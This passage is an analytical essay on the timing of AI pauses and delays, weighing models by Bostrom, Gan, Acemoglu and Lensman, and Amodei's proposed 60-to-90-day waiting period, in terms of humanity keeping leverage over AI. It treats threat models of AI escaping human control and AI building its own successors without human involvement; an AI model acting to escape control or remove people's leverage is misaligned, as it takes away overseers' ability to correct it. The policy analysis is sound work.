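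Some people would object that losing humanity's future is far more than 1,000 times worse than anything else. A larger *L* makes the other losses from waiting matter less, but it also magnifies any risk of catastrophe that waiting creates. If that risk is 2% and the other losses total 10, people should keep their leverage only if *L* is above 2,000. Above that, the choice depends almost entirely on whether waiting prevents more catastrophes than it causes. In the example, waiting removes a 2.5% chance of catastrophe and adds a 2% chance, and nobody can estimate the real probabilities that precisely.

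### Giving up leverage gradually

People can give up their leverage in stages. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many industries can adopt a technology such as generative AI while society learns how harmful its misuse could be. Cutting back may be difficult once an industry has adopted the technology, so waiting to learn more has option value. In their model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up over time.

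They find that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more productive technology brings greater benefits, but industries that could not give it up would also do greater harm if it proved dangerous.

Companies left to themselves will not adopt AI at the best pace if other people bear part of the harm. According to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a single rule for every industry would help but would generally not be enough. This makes sense for leverage, which depends much more on some industries than on others. People would lose little leverage by automating advertising, but a great deal by automating power stations, mines and chip plants. Yet Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip plants.

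### People who die while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction, has made the most detailed case that delay also does irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

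He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

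People could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. The table gives the best waiting time in years, calculated from his formula.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
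| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

In the model, long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, people gain little by waiting, and if it improves very fast, they don't need to wait long. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone dies is still about 19%.

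Bostrom also finds that discounting distant years, or giving each extra year of life less weight than the one before, generally lengthens the wait, while assuming that life would be much better after a successful launch shortens it. None of these assumptions changes the overall pattern much.

The timing of the wait matters more. Once superintelligence exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research, whereas before then they can only study weaker systems. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months after that point, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

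One version of his model includes option value directly. The people in charge don't know whether the system's initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They test it repeatedly as it becomes safer, and a dangerous system fails more often. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works better than any launch date set in advance, but only if they are willing to act on the test results.

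Bostrom's models are about launching superintelligence, not about letting humanity's leverage over it lapse. An AI could design medicines while people still ran its power stations and repaired its chips. Keeping it dependent on people might slow the building of laboratories and drug factories, but would probably lead to far fewer deaths than doing without the AI. His argument is therefore much stronger against halting AI than against keeping some control over what it needs.

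He also lists ways a pause could do lasting damage. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when pausing would help more. Research might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become oppressive.

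A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom points out that the people deciding when to launch may always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group would have its own reasons to delay. The pause, supposedly the mistake that can be undone, would then become permanent without anyone choosing that.

### Whose losses count

These results depend on counting only people who are alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the paper's conclusion reckless. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and he cares about those generations, as many living people do. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000.

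A small change to Bostrom's first model lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 49%. The change is to assume that humanity would survive without superintelligence, and that each living person values that survival as much as 1,400 extra years of their own life. If they value it as much as 10,000 extra years, the highest acceptable risk falls to 12%. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work, which gave weight to future generations, showed that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

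Häggström also objects that the paper ignores consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This objection would hold even if the paper's numbers were right, just as a surgeon who was sure that an operation would extend a patient's life would still need the patient's consent.

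In replies to other critics, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the view that only the interests of existing people matter. He treats those interests as one part of a more complicated view, like one party in a parliament, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments already act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He also agreed that progress against ageing without superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer for it.

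One critic answered that governments can care less about future people than about present ones without being indifferent to extinction. This is right, and it considerably weakens the comparison with governments. Another pointed out that the models leave out results worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. This omission matters especially for leverage, because people who lost it might survive for a long time with no way to improve their position.

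Bostrom's central point holds despite these objections. Each year of delay has victims, and people who argue for waiting have to show that it makes a catastrophe less likely. His critics give strong reasons to accept a longer wait for the same improvement in safety, but not to wait when safety doesn't improve.

### When a pause reduces the total risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a pause makes people safer. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the model, danger comes both from each step towards more powerful AI and from having the current AI in use. A pause stops only the first kind of danger, but safety research during the pause can make all later AI less dangerous.

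The benefit of a month's pause is the fraction *m* by which a month of research reduces later danger, multiplied by all the danger still to come, *A*. The cost is the danger *w* of spending another month with the current AI. A short pause therefore reduces the total risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*.

This resembles the condition in the worked example, with the danger of standing still in place of the cost of waiting.

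Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work, and the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows it down. In the first month, research removes about 50 times as much danger as the pause adds. A year's pause at that point reduces the chance of catastrophe to 40%, but only because Gan chose the value of *m* to make the model reproduce the forecasters' own guess.

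In the timing results, a pause of this kind increases the risk by about month 16, because the AI in use is already very dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. If people learn nothing from a pause and development then continues as before, the pause increases the risk whenever it happens.

This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan tested the disagreement by supposing that safety research triples in productivity as AI improves. The best time to pause was still the beginning. It moved to the ninth month only when he also supposed that half of what researchers learned early would be useless for later AI. A year's pause starting in that month reduced the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% if it began immediately. In this scenario, pausing at the best time matters much less than pausing at all.

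Gan finds that a government may be unable to guarantee both that the danger stays below a certain level and that a pause doesn't let a rival country overtake it. In his scenario, researchers have to make the final AI about 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk from all companies below roughly 5% a month. This would take at least 17 months even if they used every available chip for safety research, and a year's delay would give them 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

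One plan that works at 69% of the assumed productivity is to spend a year entirely on safety research and then resume development at its original pace. Chips become so plentiful during the year that most of them can stay on safety research afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of those services.

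Nobody knows which assumption about research productivity is realistic because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Many experts also put the risk far below 75%. His results are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting their effects. They still show that a pause has to produce knowledge, and that governments can't sensibly promise how long a pause will last without some evidence of how quickly researchers are learning.

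### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay. He had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause because he thinks that it isn't feasible, that AI's benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies should not let AI build its own successors without human involvement.

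To prevent this, he wants the law to impose a waiting period whenever a company develops a significantly more capable model. The company could not use the model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, contains the full passage.

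This has the main features of a delay with option value. Researchers could study the new model before it influenced the next one, and the agency could act on what they found. Customers could keep using the new model during the wait, so they would lose little.

Even Bostrom's first timing model would support a two-month delay if it slightly reduced the risk. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The delay would increase the life expectancy of people alive today if it reduced that chance by about a third of a percentage point. Even that would be demanding, because people would have to learn something useful within those two months.

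The delay might also be too short to matter. Eli Lifland estimates that even if, from January 2027, every improvement to a model triggered the wait, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

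Anthropic has so far promised much less than its chief executive wants the law to require. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future AI more capable. The company may lengthen this wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping control, six such waits would gain 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do.

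Häggström's arithmetic is a fair criticism of the 14-day wait as protection, but not as practice for a longer one. A company that stopped alone would also gain less time than its delay suggested, because its competitors would carry on. That is a reason for Amodei to want a law, but it would be hard to blame competition alone for a voluntary wait as short as his.

Whether a longer wait made people safer would depend on how companies used it. Gan models a similar rule, in which companies do their research with an older model, though the lag in his example is 21 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points, because AI spends longer at its most dangerous stage. Across ten versions of his scenario, the rule's effect ranges from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point reduction. Pausing development and moving the chips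 to safety research reduces the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points.

Amodei's wait would be far shorter, so its effects in either direction should be much smaller. Gan's comparison suggests the law should also require companies to spend the wait on safety research. The wait would not limit robots, mines or power stations, so it would preserve people's leverage only by delaying the AI that could run them.
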